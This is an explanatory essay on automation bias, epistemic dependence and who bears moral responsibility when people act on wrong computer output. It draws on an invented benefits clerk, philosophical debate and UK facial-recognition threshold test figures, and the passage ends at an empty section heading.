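# Automation Bias, Dependence on Computers and Human Responsibility

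## What automation bias is and what responsibility requires

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output, or lack of output, instead of checking other available information. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s with pilots and simulated flight tasks, and researchers have since looked for it among doctors, soldiers and chatbot users. The subject raises factual questions about how strong the tendency is and what makes it worse. It also raises the moral question of whether someone who relied on a computer can take responsibility for the result, or fairly be blamed for it.

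In an invented case, a clerk in a benefits office decides whether claimants keep their housing payments. Software compares each claim with tax and bank records, scores it, and flags it as suspected fraud if the score passes a level that a manager has chosen. It flags a man whose income seems to have doubled. His file contains a letter from his employer explaining that the extra money was a single payment of back wages. The clerk must sign the decision. She signs it, and the man's payments stop even though the flag was wrong.

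Engineers call the manager's chosen level an acceptance threshold, and a wrong flag a false hit. The clerk made a commission error when she acted on the false hit, which means she acted on wrong computer advice. Suppose the next claim raises no flag, although the file shows two different addresses for the same tenant, and she approves it without noticing. She has then made an omission error, which means she missed a problem because the computer did not flag it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments, the psychologist Linda Skitka used these terms for the main ways an automated aid can lead people into error.

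Skitka's account of commission errors covers both people who never check the advice and people who follow it despite contrary signs. The clerk may not have read the employer's letter, or she may have read it and trusted the score more. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first case "weak" automation bias and the second "strong". They think the difference matters morally. Not reading the letter looks like ordinary negligence, whereas a clerk who reads it and signs anyway has handed her judgement over to the software.

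Complacency is closely related to automation bias. It means reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, and it builds up with experience. After two years of sound flags, for example, the clerk opens fewer files. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that complacency overlaps with their weak form of bias, and in practice the two are hard to distinguish.

Over-reliance means accepting computer output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, defines the terms similarly. Both terms describe how a person's action compares with the right answer, but not why the person took it. A clerk who signs every flag without reading it has the same habit every day, but she over-relies only when the flag is wrong.

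Writers use "automation bias" in different senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, last revised 2023) applies the term to relying on automated systems either too much or too little. As an example of relying too little, it describes a radiation-machine operator who had learned to ignore the machine's constant error messages. Most experimenters use the term only for relying too much. Jovchevski and colleagues surveyed studies that treat automation bias as excessive trust and found that all but one left out the opposite tendency, which other researchers call "disuse" or "algorithm aversion". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, also reserve the term for people who rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. They add that the bias's size and persistence seem to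 vary with the task, the interface and how far people must account for their decisions, so a single figure for its strength would mean little. From here on, "automation bias" refers only to excessive reliance.

### Three conditions for responsibility

Philosophers disagree about much of moral responsibility, including whether it requires free will, but most accounts share three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets out. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over events, must have been in a position to know and weigh the likely consequences, and must have been free to act otherwise. Using a computer can make all three conditions harder for the clerk to meet.

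Her signature stopped the payments, so she plainly helped cause the harm. But so did the programmer who decided which records to compare, the manager who set the threshold and the payroll office that entered the back wages as ordinary income. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Her contribution is smaller still if the office's system sends out a refusal after five days whether or not she signs. More generally, as Bovens and Zouridis argued in 2002, automation in public administration has moved responsibility from the officials who meet citizens to the managers and computer experts who turn rules into code. This doesn't mean that nobody is responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people in such cases could have acted differently, and the difficulty is identifying afterwards the right person to answer for the harm.

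Opacity, the user's inability to see how the system reached its output, bears on the knowledge condition. The encyclopedia's example is the risk scores that judges in several American states use in sentencing and parole decisions. Judges did not fully understand how the software calculated the scores, partly because the method was a company's property. The clerk may not understand her system any better. If her file held only the flag, she would be in a state of epistemic dependence, which means having to rely on another person or a system for a belief one cannot test oneself. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven starts from positions like hers when he argues that users who cannot check a computer are not to blame for following it.

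The invented clerk, however, had the letter, which was independent evidence because it bore on the same question but did not come from the system she was checking. She also did not need to understand the scoring to know that flags are sometimes wrong, or what happens to a household when its rent money stops. The condition concerns what she could reasonably have known about the consequences of signing, and not understanding how the system works only sometimes prevents a user from knowing them. A system's opacity is the strongest excuse when it leaves the user unable to tell a good flag from a bad one.

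The clerk may have full authority on paper but less freedom in practice if signing takes one click while overruling the flag takes a written defence and a supervisor's approval. The encyclopedia describes officials who have little opportunity to question or change the software's decisions. Its extreme example is the breath-test lock, which leaves a driver who fails the test with hardly any choice. Most pressure is milder. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. Someone in that position is still free to refuse, so the pressure reduces their blame without removing it. This fits the encyclopedia's view that people have autonomy in degrees.

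Sometimes a harm occurs and no one seems to meet the conditions for blame. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004, and argued that such gaps grow as people lose direct control over what computers do. There isn't necessarily a gap when the clerk is blameless, because someone else may be to blame. If the manager knew that one flag in five was false and kept the threshold where it was, the manager may clearly meet all three conditions.

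### Taking responsibility and being held responsible

The conditions above govern blame, which comes after the event. People also speak of taking responsibility before the event, as when a surgeon takes charge of an operation. This means knowingly accepting the duty to get a decision right and to answer for it. Being held responsible means being blamed, punished or made liable once something has gone wrong.

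Taking responsibility for a decision is different from being held responsible for it, and either can happen without the other. Imagine that the clerk had read the letter, telephoned the employer and been given false information. She would have taken responsibility for the decision and done what it demanded. Few people would blame her for the error, though she would still owe the claimant a correction and an explanation. Now imagine a clerk whose supervisor tells her that the signature is a formality and gives her three hundred files a day. If a newspaper later prints her name, others will have held her responsible for a duty she never knowingly accepted and had no means of carrying out.

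According to the encyclopedia, the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn complained that his profession thinks almost entirely about blame and therefore about excuses. In one of his cases, a programmer wrote the code to raise and lower an X-ray device on its pole. The programmer solved the problem as set but did not consider that a patient might be lying underneath, and the device crushed one. Gotterbarn argues that the duty to think about the patient existed before anyone was hurt and did not depend on a court enforcing it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci say there is a gap in "active" responsibility when the people who design, control or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to act on duties of this kind. An office can have such a gap for years before a false hit does any damage.

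A person's earlier choices can also affect what others may fairly blame her for later. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time he crashes, but people still blame him because he chose to drink. Similarly, if a clerk learned in training how often the flags fail and then agreed to sign them unread, her ignorance about a particular claim is a weak excuse.

### Why a wrong decision does not prove bias

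The clerk's signature on a false hit may not be a case of automation bias, though it looks like one. She might have noticed the doubled income and refused the claim without any software. In that case, she and the software made the same mistake, and nothing shows that one led to the other.

Experimenters deal with this by asking for one decision before the advice and another after it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on computer-aided diagnosis that follows a scheme from Max Schemmer and colleagues with four outcomes.

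| First decision | Advice | After the advice, the person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | keeps the decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | changes it | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | changes it | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | keeps the decision | Incorrect self-reliance |

Researchers exclude cases where the person's first decision already agrees with the advice, because they can't tell whether she relied on the computer or on herself. Over-reliance in this scheme is therefore narrower than simply accepting wrong output. Researchers then calculate how often people who were right at first kept their decision when the advice was wrong (relative self-reliance), and how often people who were wrong at first switched when the advice was right (relative AI reliance). A perfect score on each is 1.

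The choice of measure can greatly change how much over-reliance we find. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 honest claimants and the clerk refuses 40 of them. That looks like over-reliance in 40 per cent of cases. Suppose also that she had read the same files beforehand without the flags, and had wrongly refused 30 of those 40 people. She then changed 10 of her 70 correct decisions after seeing the flags, so her relative self-reliance is 60/70, or about 0.86. Most of her wrong refusals come from misjudging income records, and fewer come from relying on the software.

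Experiments that ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's could understate automation bias, because people who have just committed themselves to an answer may well be harder to sway than a clerk who has not. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people make their own prediction first, partly so that nobody simply adopts the AI's answer without forming a view. In real work, the flag is usually on the screen when the clerk opens the file, and the worry is that the clerk will form no view. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis counted, 20 had people decide in steps, only 4 showed the advice together with the task (some did both), and 20 tested novices.

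A comparison group avoids that difficulty. In one of Skitka's experiments, students with a monitoring aid missed on average 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to report, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Without the unaided group, the misses could have been due to inattention. However, a comparison of averages shows an aid's general effect and cannot establish what a particular clerk would have decided alone. Other studies measure only whether people with AI advice decide better than people without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes this approach from measuring over-reliance itself. If the software is good enough, clerks who follow its advice without ever opening a file could easily decide better than clerks without it.

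Whether an error counts as automation bias also depends on what other information the person had. Jovchevski and colleagues treat contradicting evidence as part of the concept. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction may show automation bias if his instruments visibly contradict it, but not if no reading does. The evidence must be accessible enough that someone with the right training could recognise the conflict if she made the effort. An employer's letter in the file meets that standard, but a record in another agency's database that the clerk cannot open does not. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. That is sensible as ethics, but nobody can then classify the error until they have decided how much work an employer may fairly demand, and an experimenter who simply counts mistakes will draw the line elsewhere.

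Even with the letter open in front of her, a clerk who is unsure of her own reading could rationally defer to software that has a better record than she does. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference is often rational, particularly where a system reliably outperforms people at something they cannot verify, but they deny that low confidence always excuses it. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy. He defers to a high-risk score although he knows that the system's data contain too few people with irregular earnings like this applicant's. He had a specific reason to distrust the score in this case, and the system's good general record does not remove that reason. This seems right, but it makes strong bias hard to detect from outside, because an observer has to know what the officer knew about the system as well as what he decided.

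No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Philosophers can work out what follows about blame if a user had no means of checking, but not how many users are in that position. Engineers who run software at different acceptance thresholds can count the false hits that would reach a clerk, but not determine what she would do with them. Controlled experiments are the best way to show that advice caused an error, because they can compare how people perform with and without it, but the participants are mostly volunteers with little at stake. Observation of people at work involves real stakes but often lacks that comparison. It can also follow staff for long enough to look for deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a system for it. Accident investigators reconstruct one event in great detail, but they study cases that ended badly, so their reports show how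 reliance can lead to harm but not how often it does. Courts and legislatures decide who must answer for an error. A judgment against a clerk is good evidence of how a society assigns responsibility, but it does not settle whether she met the three conditions.

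## The argument that users who cannot check a computer are not to blame

In 1998 Jeroen van den Hoven argued that some computer users are "epistemically enslaved" to their systems and are not morally responsible for disasters that follow from the systems' errors. He was writing about public officials, but the argument applies equally to pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else who must act quickly on information from a computer and cannot test it.

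The argument starts from epistemic dependence. The philosopher John Hardwig gave his own reliance on physicists as an example. He had good reason to think they had good reason to accept the theory of relativity, but he could not assess the theory himself. Van den Hoven extended the idea to machines. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) quotes his definition, in which a user depends on a system if she can explain what she did only by referring to the system, and may have no "system independent reasons" to give. If she departs from its output, she cannot defend her decision.

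An enslaved user must also work in what van den Hoven calls an epistemic niche, which meets four conditions:

- Nobody can monitor or keep track of everything the computers are doing.
- The user has to decide, has very little time, and cannot get expert help from outside.
- The system may contain errors, such as a flawed model of the world, programming bugs, or behaviour that nobody predicted when engineers connected it to other systems.
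- The user therefore cannot question the system in the way that people question human experts to find out whether they are reliable.

Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, reconstructs the rest of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some users are epistemically dependent on an expert system and work in an epistemic niche that includes it. These users are epistemically enslaved.
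2. An enslaved user does not know the grounds for the claims she accepts as true, so she lacks intellectual autonomy.
3. Without intellectual autonomy, she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others.
4. Deciding for oneself and accounting to others are part of moral autonomy, which moral responsibility requires.
5. Therefore an enslaved user is not morally responsible for a disaster that results from her use of the system, even if she helped to cause it.

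Van den Hoven supports the second step by arguing that people cannot simply choose what to believe, and that a user's training teaches her to accept the system's picture of the world as accurate. He concludes that she has no choice but to believe what the system reports.

Van den Hoven did not mean to excuse users entirely. Someone with a task has a duty to complete it and to do no harm in the process. He adds a "meta-task responsibility", the duty to make sure that conditions allow her to do both. Before relying on the fraud software, the clerk from the benefits office would have to make sure that she could use it without stopping honest people's payments. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven gives this duty to IT professionals as well as users. Enslavement is therefore only a partial excuse, because a user who is helpless when the wrong output appears may still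 be responsible for the conditions that made her helpless.

### Rooksby's two objections

Emma Rooksby first objects that epistemic enslavement is too common to have the consequences van den Hoven attributes to it. Most people lack the skill to cross-examine their car mechanic or the makers of their power tools and even their glasses, and have no way of finding mistakes these experts may have made. Of the four conditions, only time pressure adds anything to ordinary dependence on experts, and people often have to decide quickly. If enslavement removed responsibility, we would be responsible for much less than we normally assume. Rooksby also thinks it matters little that the "expert" is a machine. When software fails, its maker may or may not deserve blame, just as when a power tool fails.

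This objection succeeds against van den Hoven's explanation of the excuse. Nobody thinks that a person loses her standing as a moral agent by wearing glasses, so dependence and haste can't be enough to remove it. But the objection is weaker against the excuse itself, because an excuse can be common and still be good. If a mechanic passes faulty brakes and the driver then hits a cyclist, we don't usually blame the driver, and we don't need to suppose that he lost his autonomy.

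Rooksby considers her second objection the more substantial. Even if people can't choose their beliefs, she argues, it doesn't follow that a user must believe whatever the computer reports, any more than a driver must believe the fuel gauge. She borrows the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which is feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which is deciding to use it as a premise. A controller might see a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear. The controller may still believe that the runway is not clear, yet accept the report because the system is usually more reliable than she is. If this ends in a crash, she can argue that deferring was rational, but she can't claim that she was unable to do anything else.

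The example may show only that fewer users are enslaved than van den Hoven thought. A controller who can see the runway has a reason that is independent of the system, so by his own definition she is arguably not dependent on it. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is a similar case. In 1983 an early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles with the highest level of certainty, and Petrov had about 25 minutes before they might strike. As Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recount, he decided after five minutes that it was probably a false alarm, partly because he distrusted the system and partly because he doubted that a first strike would consist of only five missiles. Despite the extreme pressure, he could draw on general knowledge that had not come from the computer.

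A user is also fairly well protected from blame if the argument is that she deferred to the computer rationally, rather than that she was compelled to, since we rarely blame people for doing what was reasonable. But she now has to show that deferring was reasonable.

The other half of Rooksby's second objection is stronger. French police officers once shot and killed a driver because a computer had wrongly listed the car as stolen. Suppose they had no choice but to believe the listing. The computer had not recommended any course of action, and Rooksby assumes they could have responded less violently. Their ignorance would excuse their belief, but not the shooting. She relies on Ronald Milo's test, under which ignorance excuses an act only if the person could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance and, given that ignorance, could not have avoided the act. Similarly, a clerk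 who cannot check a flag may still be able to write to the claimant before stopping his rent money. Rooksby concedes that some systems give orders and leave the user no reasonable alternative. She claims only that users with discretion are answerable for what they did, and leaves open whether they deserve blame.

### Whether accepting the dependent position is a fault

Milo's test leads back to the earlier duty, because a user might reasonably have been expected to avoid becoming so ignorant. Rooksby thinks van den Hoven puts too much of this duty on individuals. She imagines a man who has to feed his dog. He must keep Saturday free, know which bus goes to the butcher and, if his plan depends on the shop having chicken livers, make sure that it has them. Everyone has duties like the first two, which concern one's own abilities. In an organisation, however, the group has the duty to see that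 the equipment works and that colleagues do their part, until it assigns that duty to someone.

Giving that wider duty to every employee would create two problems. First, a clerk with no training in software cannot find its bugs, nor could she judge the report of an expert she asked to look for them. Second, information systems pass on what people have entered as well as what the computer has generated, and the user may not know which is which. A junior employee would then be responsible for detecting false information from her own superiors.

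A user is rarely to blame just for taking a job that involves a system she cannot check. Refusing the job may cause her hardship, and someone else would take it anyway. She may be to blame for skipping the training, or for telling nobody when she notices that the flags are wrong for one kind of claimant. Rooksby points out that few employees spend their whole day under the pressure van den Hoven describes, so most have some time to notice and report oddities. Rooksby also wants employers to provide the time, the training and an anonymous way to complain.

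Rooksby admits that this approach may leave no obvious individual to answer for a disaster, and that it works best for a group of equals, which most offices are not. Where managers decide who does what, they can be held responsible for failing to give anyone the job of testing the software. There is therefore a much stronger case for blaming the manager who created the dependent position than for blaming the clerk who accepted it.

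### Opacity and missing independent evidence

Van den Hoven's conditions combine two obstacles to checking a computer, opacity and a lack of independent evidence, and a user can face either without the other. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp define epistemic dependence by the second, so that a user is dependent to the extent that it is difficult for her to verify the output independently. Their extreme example is an algorithm that flips a coin to choose between two answers. Anyone can understand the algorithm completely, but a person who has to choose with no other information is still dependent on it.

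In the original case, the clerk faces only the first obstacle, because she has the employer's letter and can reject the flag without learning anything about the scoring.

Now suppose the office takes away the files and gives her only a screen. It also replaces the software with one published rule, which flags anyone whose bank deposits have at least doubled since last year. The man's deposits went from £11,000 to £23,000. The clerk understands the rule and can do the sum herself to confirm that the computer applied it correctly. But she cannot tell whether the increase came from a single payment of back wages or an undeclared second job, so her check fails even though the system is perfectly transparent.

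Transparency does help the clerk. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use a distinction from epistemology between two kinds of "defeater", meaning information that weakens the case for a claim. The letter is a rebutting defeater because it directly suggests that the flag is false. The fact that the rule ignores one-off payments is an undercutting defeater because it makes the flag weaker evidence without suggesting that this man is honest. Knowing this gives the clerk a good reason to ask for his papers, but if she has to decide today, she won't know what they contain.

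It can be hard to say whether independent evidence was available. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship had a log of commercial flights, and one of its screens showed that the plane was climbing, which an attacking aircraft would not have done. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp blame the operators because this information was readily available. They are more lenient towards hiring managers who rely on software to score recorded job interviews, because employers rarely give them time to watch the recordings. Yet they also report that the crew worked in a dark room, that the ship's sharp turns sent documents flying, and that the screen was far from the people tracking the flight. By this account, the crew's evidence was not obviously easier to use than the managers'.

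### Whether a good track record is enough

If a system is usually right, a user may not need to see how it works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this view for medical AI under the name "computational reliabilism". In their imagined example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, medical staff can justifiably trust a dose if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not an artefact of the model, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement, none of which requires anyone to follow the computation. They doubt that explanations could replace this evidence, because a program that claims to explain an opaque algorithm may be just as opaque and would itself need justifying.

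This answers the first obstacle well but does little about the second. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 fraud flags are correct. The clerk without files can be 95 per cent confident in each flag, including the 50 false ones. If she acts on them all, she will wrongly stop 50 payments, and she cannot tell from the track record whose they are. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp likewise write that a sense of overall reliability offers little help in individual cases. They add that some users never get the feedback they need to form that sense. A hiring manager, for example, does not meet the good candidates whom the software rejected.

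A system's record may also cover the wrong cases. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that AI systems are typically reliable over a limited range of inputs and unreliable over all possible ones. A user assessing an unusual claimant may not know whether the case falls within that range. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one very serious error can also undermine trust in a system, even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates this difficulty with a program that identifies suspects by their faces. A mistake does less harm when investigators also have DNA evidence, but it becomes a serious problem when they have none. He replies that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability is missing, incorrect or inadequate, and he sets out conditions under which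 people should suspend or revise their trust. His answer could help a laboratory decide whether to keep using a program, but it is less useful to an investigator who has one match and nothing to compare it with.

Durán and Jongsma could accept most of this, because they don't think that trusting a result is enough to justify acting on it. If a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, doctors must still weigh that risk against the side effects of antibiotics. Some would give the drugs at once, while others would wait for symptoms.

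The reliabilist reply mostly supports excusing the user. If her employer tested the software properly and told her the results, she had good reason to follow a flag she could not check. If she knew nobody had tested it, her excuse is much weaker.

### Neglecting contrary evidence and deferring despite it

Van den Hoven's excuse does not cover a clerk who could easily read the letter herself. If she never reads it, Jovchevski and colleagues treat her weak automation bias as negligence, at least in high-stakes work. She means no harm, but she exposes the claimant to an avoidable risk when her role required more care and she could have known better. The charge applies only when the person can use the evidence in practice, so it does not apply to a hiring manager who has no time to watch the recording.

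Strong bias is not carelessness, because the clerk has read the letter before she follows the flag. Jovchevski and colleagues describe it as epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. They offer three arguments that this compromises her autonomy:

- Autonomous action requires a minimum of consistency. A clerk who believes the letter but acts on the belief that the man is a fraud has two beliefs that she could easily recognise as incompatible.
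- Deference may undermine her capacity to revise her own beliefs.
- An organisation that cultivates too much trust in its software weakens the resources its staff need to regard themselves as legitimate decision-makers.

They consider the third argument the strongest and admit that the other two hold only in some cases or under certain conditions. Cohen's distinction shows one way the first can fail. If the clerk believes the letter and merely accepts the flag for the purpose of her decision, her beliefs are consistent, but the claimant still loses his money.

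Van den Hoven treats lost autonomy as a reason to excuse the user, while Jovchevski and colleagues treat it as part of what the user did wrong. The two views are compatible if blame depends on whether the user could have avoided the loss. Rooksby's controller is the hard case, because she defers to a system that is more reliable than she is. But she can easily check for a plane in plain view, so the allowance that Jovchevski and colleagues make for outputs people cannot check does not cover her. If she had time to delay the landing and did not, the system's good record does little to excuse her.

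### When following the computer becomes a duty

Van den Hoven has since helped develop a version of the argument that does not need the claim about compelled belief. In *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) consider clinicians who use machine-learning systems in life-critical care. They argue that dependence becomes harmful when a clinician cannot assess an output on the spot and is therefore morally obliged to comply with it, because refusing would mean taking a risk that she could not justify at the time.

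A system may recommend an immediate dose of a drug when the doctor has only a vague feeling that the dose is wrong. She is free to refuse, and may not believe the recommendation, but if she refuses and the patient dies, she will have no reason to give for refusing. Rooksby's point about belief and acceptance does not answer this version of the argument. If she really is obliged to follow the recommendation, it is hard to see how anyone could fairly blame her for doing so. Pozzi and colleagues look for the remedy in the design of the doctor's working environment, over which she may have little control.

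The obligation arises only if the doctor has nothing else to go on, and she often has other grounds for her decision. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe a hypothetical patient who is 75, stable, and has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. An AI system that performs about as well as human clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Clinical guidelines leave the choice open, and the patient worries about the drugs because of earlier bad experiences. The doctor can explain why she departed from the system's recommendation even if she cannot see how the system reached it.

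### The responsibility gap

If the user has a good excuse, someone else may be to blame, such as the programmer. But Matthias argued in 2004 that responsibility gaps grow as people lose control over computers. He was writing about machines that learn, whose makers cannot fully predict what they will do. The programmer may therefore have an excuse too.

Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already use machines they do not fully understand, such as MRI scanners. They argue that doctors have enough control and understanding to be responsible for operating these machines, including for mistakes that the machines cause. This is a good reply to the idea that opacity alone removes responsibility, but it is weaker where independent evidence is missing. A doctor who doubts a scan can examine the patient or order another test, while the clerk without files has no similar way to check. Durán and Jongsma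 are also discussing accountability, and a doctor can owe a patient an explanation without deserving blame.

Even when the user is not to blame, someone decided to install the system and to make people act on output they could not check. People controlled that decision, however unpredictable the software was. A gap in responsibility remains only if the people who made the decision took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the kind of harm that followed.

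How often users are really in the position that van den Hoven describes depends on how many of them can open the file, how long they have for each case, how often the computer is wrong, and what they do when they see contrary evidence. Settling this takes data as well as argument. Rooksby's claim that enslavement is common and the reply that a real user can usually look out of a window or pick up a telephone both rest on everyday examples, and neither side has counted how often such cases occur.

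## How an acceptance threshold sets the number of false hits

A computer's acceptance threshold partly determines how often it misleads its users. In the benefits office, the manager chose the threshold. Police chiefs choose the threshold for face-matching software, and the UK government has published tests of that software at several settings.

### From two photographs to a hit

Police use retrospective facial recognition after a crime, when they have a picture of an unknown person from, say, a shop camera or a doorbell. Engineers call this picture the probe image. The software compares it with a database of reference images, such as the photographs that police take of people in custody. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, described the process in a 2026 briefing. It runs roughly as follows:

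1. The software finds the face in the probe image.
2. It converts the facial features into a template, which is a set of numbers.
3. It compares this template with the template of each reference image and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It drops every pair that scores below the acceptance threshold and lists the rest for an officer to look at.

The score measures resemblance, so 0.80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. Makers use different scales, so 0.60 on one product may be a stricter setting than 0.70 on another. Without a threshold, the software always returns somebody, because one face in the database must be the closest even if police have never photographed the suspect.

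Two pictures of the same person (a true pair) usually get a high score, and pictures of two different people (a false pair) usually get a low one. A graph of the scores would have two humps. If there were a gap between the humps, a threshold in the gap would accept every true pair and no false ones. But the humps often overlap, because bad light can make a person hard to recognise and some strangers look alike.

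Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested software from the company NEC and found a small overlap between the scores of true and false pairs. Excluding a pair of identical twins, the highest score for a false pair was 0.653. In thirteen of the about 4,000 searches that had a true pair to find, the true pair scored below 0.653, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes. A threshold just above 0.653 would have lost those thirteen matches, and any threshold low enough to keep them all would have accepted some false pairs. One volunteer scored above 0.60 against five strangers, and Mansfield could not find out why.

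### Two rates, and the share of hits that are correct

Testers describe a threshold's effect with two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return anyone. A search that returns thirty people counts as one false positive, the same as a search that returns one.

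An officer looking at a hit wants to know something else, which is how likely it is to be correct. That also depends on how many of the people she searches for are in the database at all. If *p* is that proportion, then:

share of hits that are correct = (*p* × true positive rate) ÷ [(*p* × true positive rate) + ((1 − *p*) × false positive rate)]

The top line gives the searches that find the right person, and the bottom line adds those that return only strangers because the right person is not there.

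### The test of the police software

UK police search the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), by the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, reports a test of the version they use. The 401 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The laboratory combined their photographs with about 180,000 custody images from the Metropolitan Police, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's reference photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

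| Threshold | False positive identification rate | True positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the software is very good at finding someone who is in the database. It is less reliable when the person is absent, and only the threshold stops it from returning a stranger instead.

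Strangers were much more common in searches for some groups than for others:

| Group | False positive rate at 0.80 | False positive rate at 0.70 | True positive rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |

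At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5 per cent for Black people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. The gap between white people and the other two groups was statistically significant. People over 41 had far fewer false hits than younger people. Newspapers reported that false hits were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for white women. That ratio is very uncertain because the figure for white women is probably based on about one search, but a large difference almost certainly exists.

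Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false hits and with them this difference, but the software now found 98 per cent of the Asian volunteers and only 87 per cent of the Black ones. A missed match usually lets the suspect in the probe image escape notice, whereas a false hit affects somebody in the database, who usually belongs to the same group as the suspect and may have had nothing to do with the crime.

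### What happens in 1,000 searches

Suppose that police run 1,000 searches and that 100 of the people they are looking for are in the database. The laboratory's rates would give these results:

| Threshold | Correct hits | False hits | Share of hits that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 1.8 | 98% |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 24.3 | 80% |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 117.9 | 46% |
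| 0.70 | 99.8 | 293.4 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 adds about 2 correct hits and about 292 false ones. An officer could trust almost every hit at 0.85, but three in four would be wrong at 0.70.

Each step down also adds more false hits per extra correct hit than the one before. Going from 0.90 to 0.85 adds more correct hits than false ones. From 0.85 to 0.80, each extra correct hit comes with about 14 false hits, and from 0.75 to 0.70 it comes with nearly 600. The last figure is rough because the gain in correct hits comes from only about ten of the test searches.

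The true positive rate is different from the share of hits that are correct, though the two are easily confused. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the software returns a match in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting police use, provided the true match is in the database. At a threshold of 0.70, the true positive rate is 99.8 per cent, but only a quarter of the hits in the example are correct.

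The share of hits that are correct depends heavily on how many of the people searched for are in the database. At a threshold of 0.70, about 75 per cent of hits are correct if 500 of the 1,000 people are in the database, but only 3 per cent are correct if 10 are. At 0.85, the same change lowers the share only from nearly 100 per cent to 83 per cent. A force that searches mostly for people with criminal records could therefore find a low threshold tolerable, while a force that searches for people the police have never arrested would get mostly false hits from the same software at that threshold.

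The example simplifies police work in several ways, and the simplifications do not all push in the same direction.

The volunteers came in roughly equal numbers from groups with very different error rates. When the laboratory adjusted the results to match the ethnicity and sex of people police arrest, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.70 fell from about 33 per cent to 13 per cent. At that rate, the example would have 117 false hits instead of 293, and 46 per cent of hits would be correct. The errors would still be unevenly distributed. Black women made up about 1 per cent of the arrests but would be 9 per cent of the strangers at the top of the lists.

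Police photographs are often worse than the ones in the test. The test's photographers usually retook a picture if it was blurred or the volunteer's eyes were shut, and they took all the pictures of each person within a day or two, so nobody had aged. Police may have only a dark frame from a street camera and a custody photograph from years ago. A joint review in Scotland found that a "sizeable portion" of custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. Poor pictures can lower the scores of true pairs, so a strict threshold may lose more correct hits in police work than it did in the test.

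The example also assumes that each search returns one result. In practice, a search may return a list with the right person and several strangers, or only strangers. The share of listed faces that belong to the right person could therefore be well below the share of searches that found him.

### Why a larger database produces more false hits

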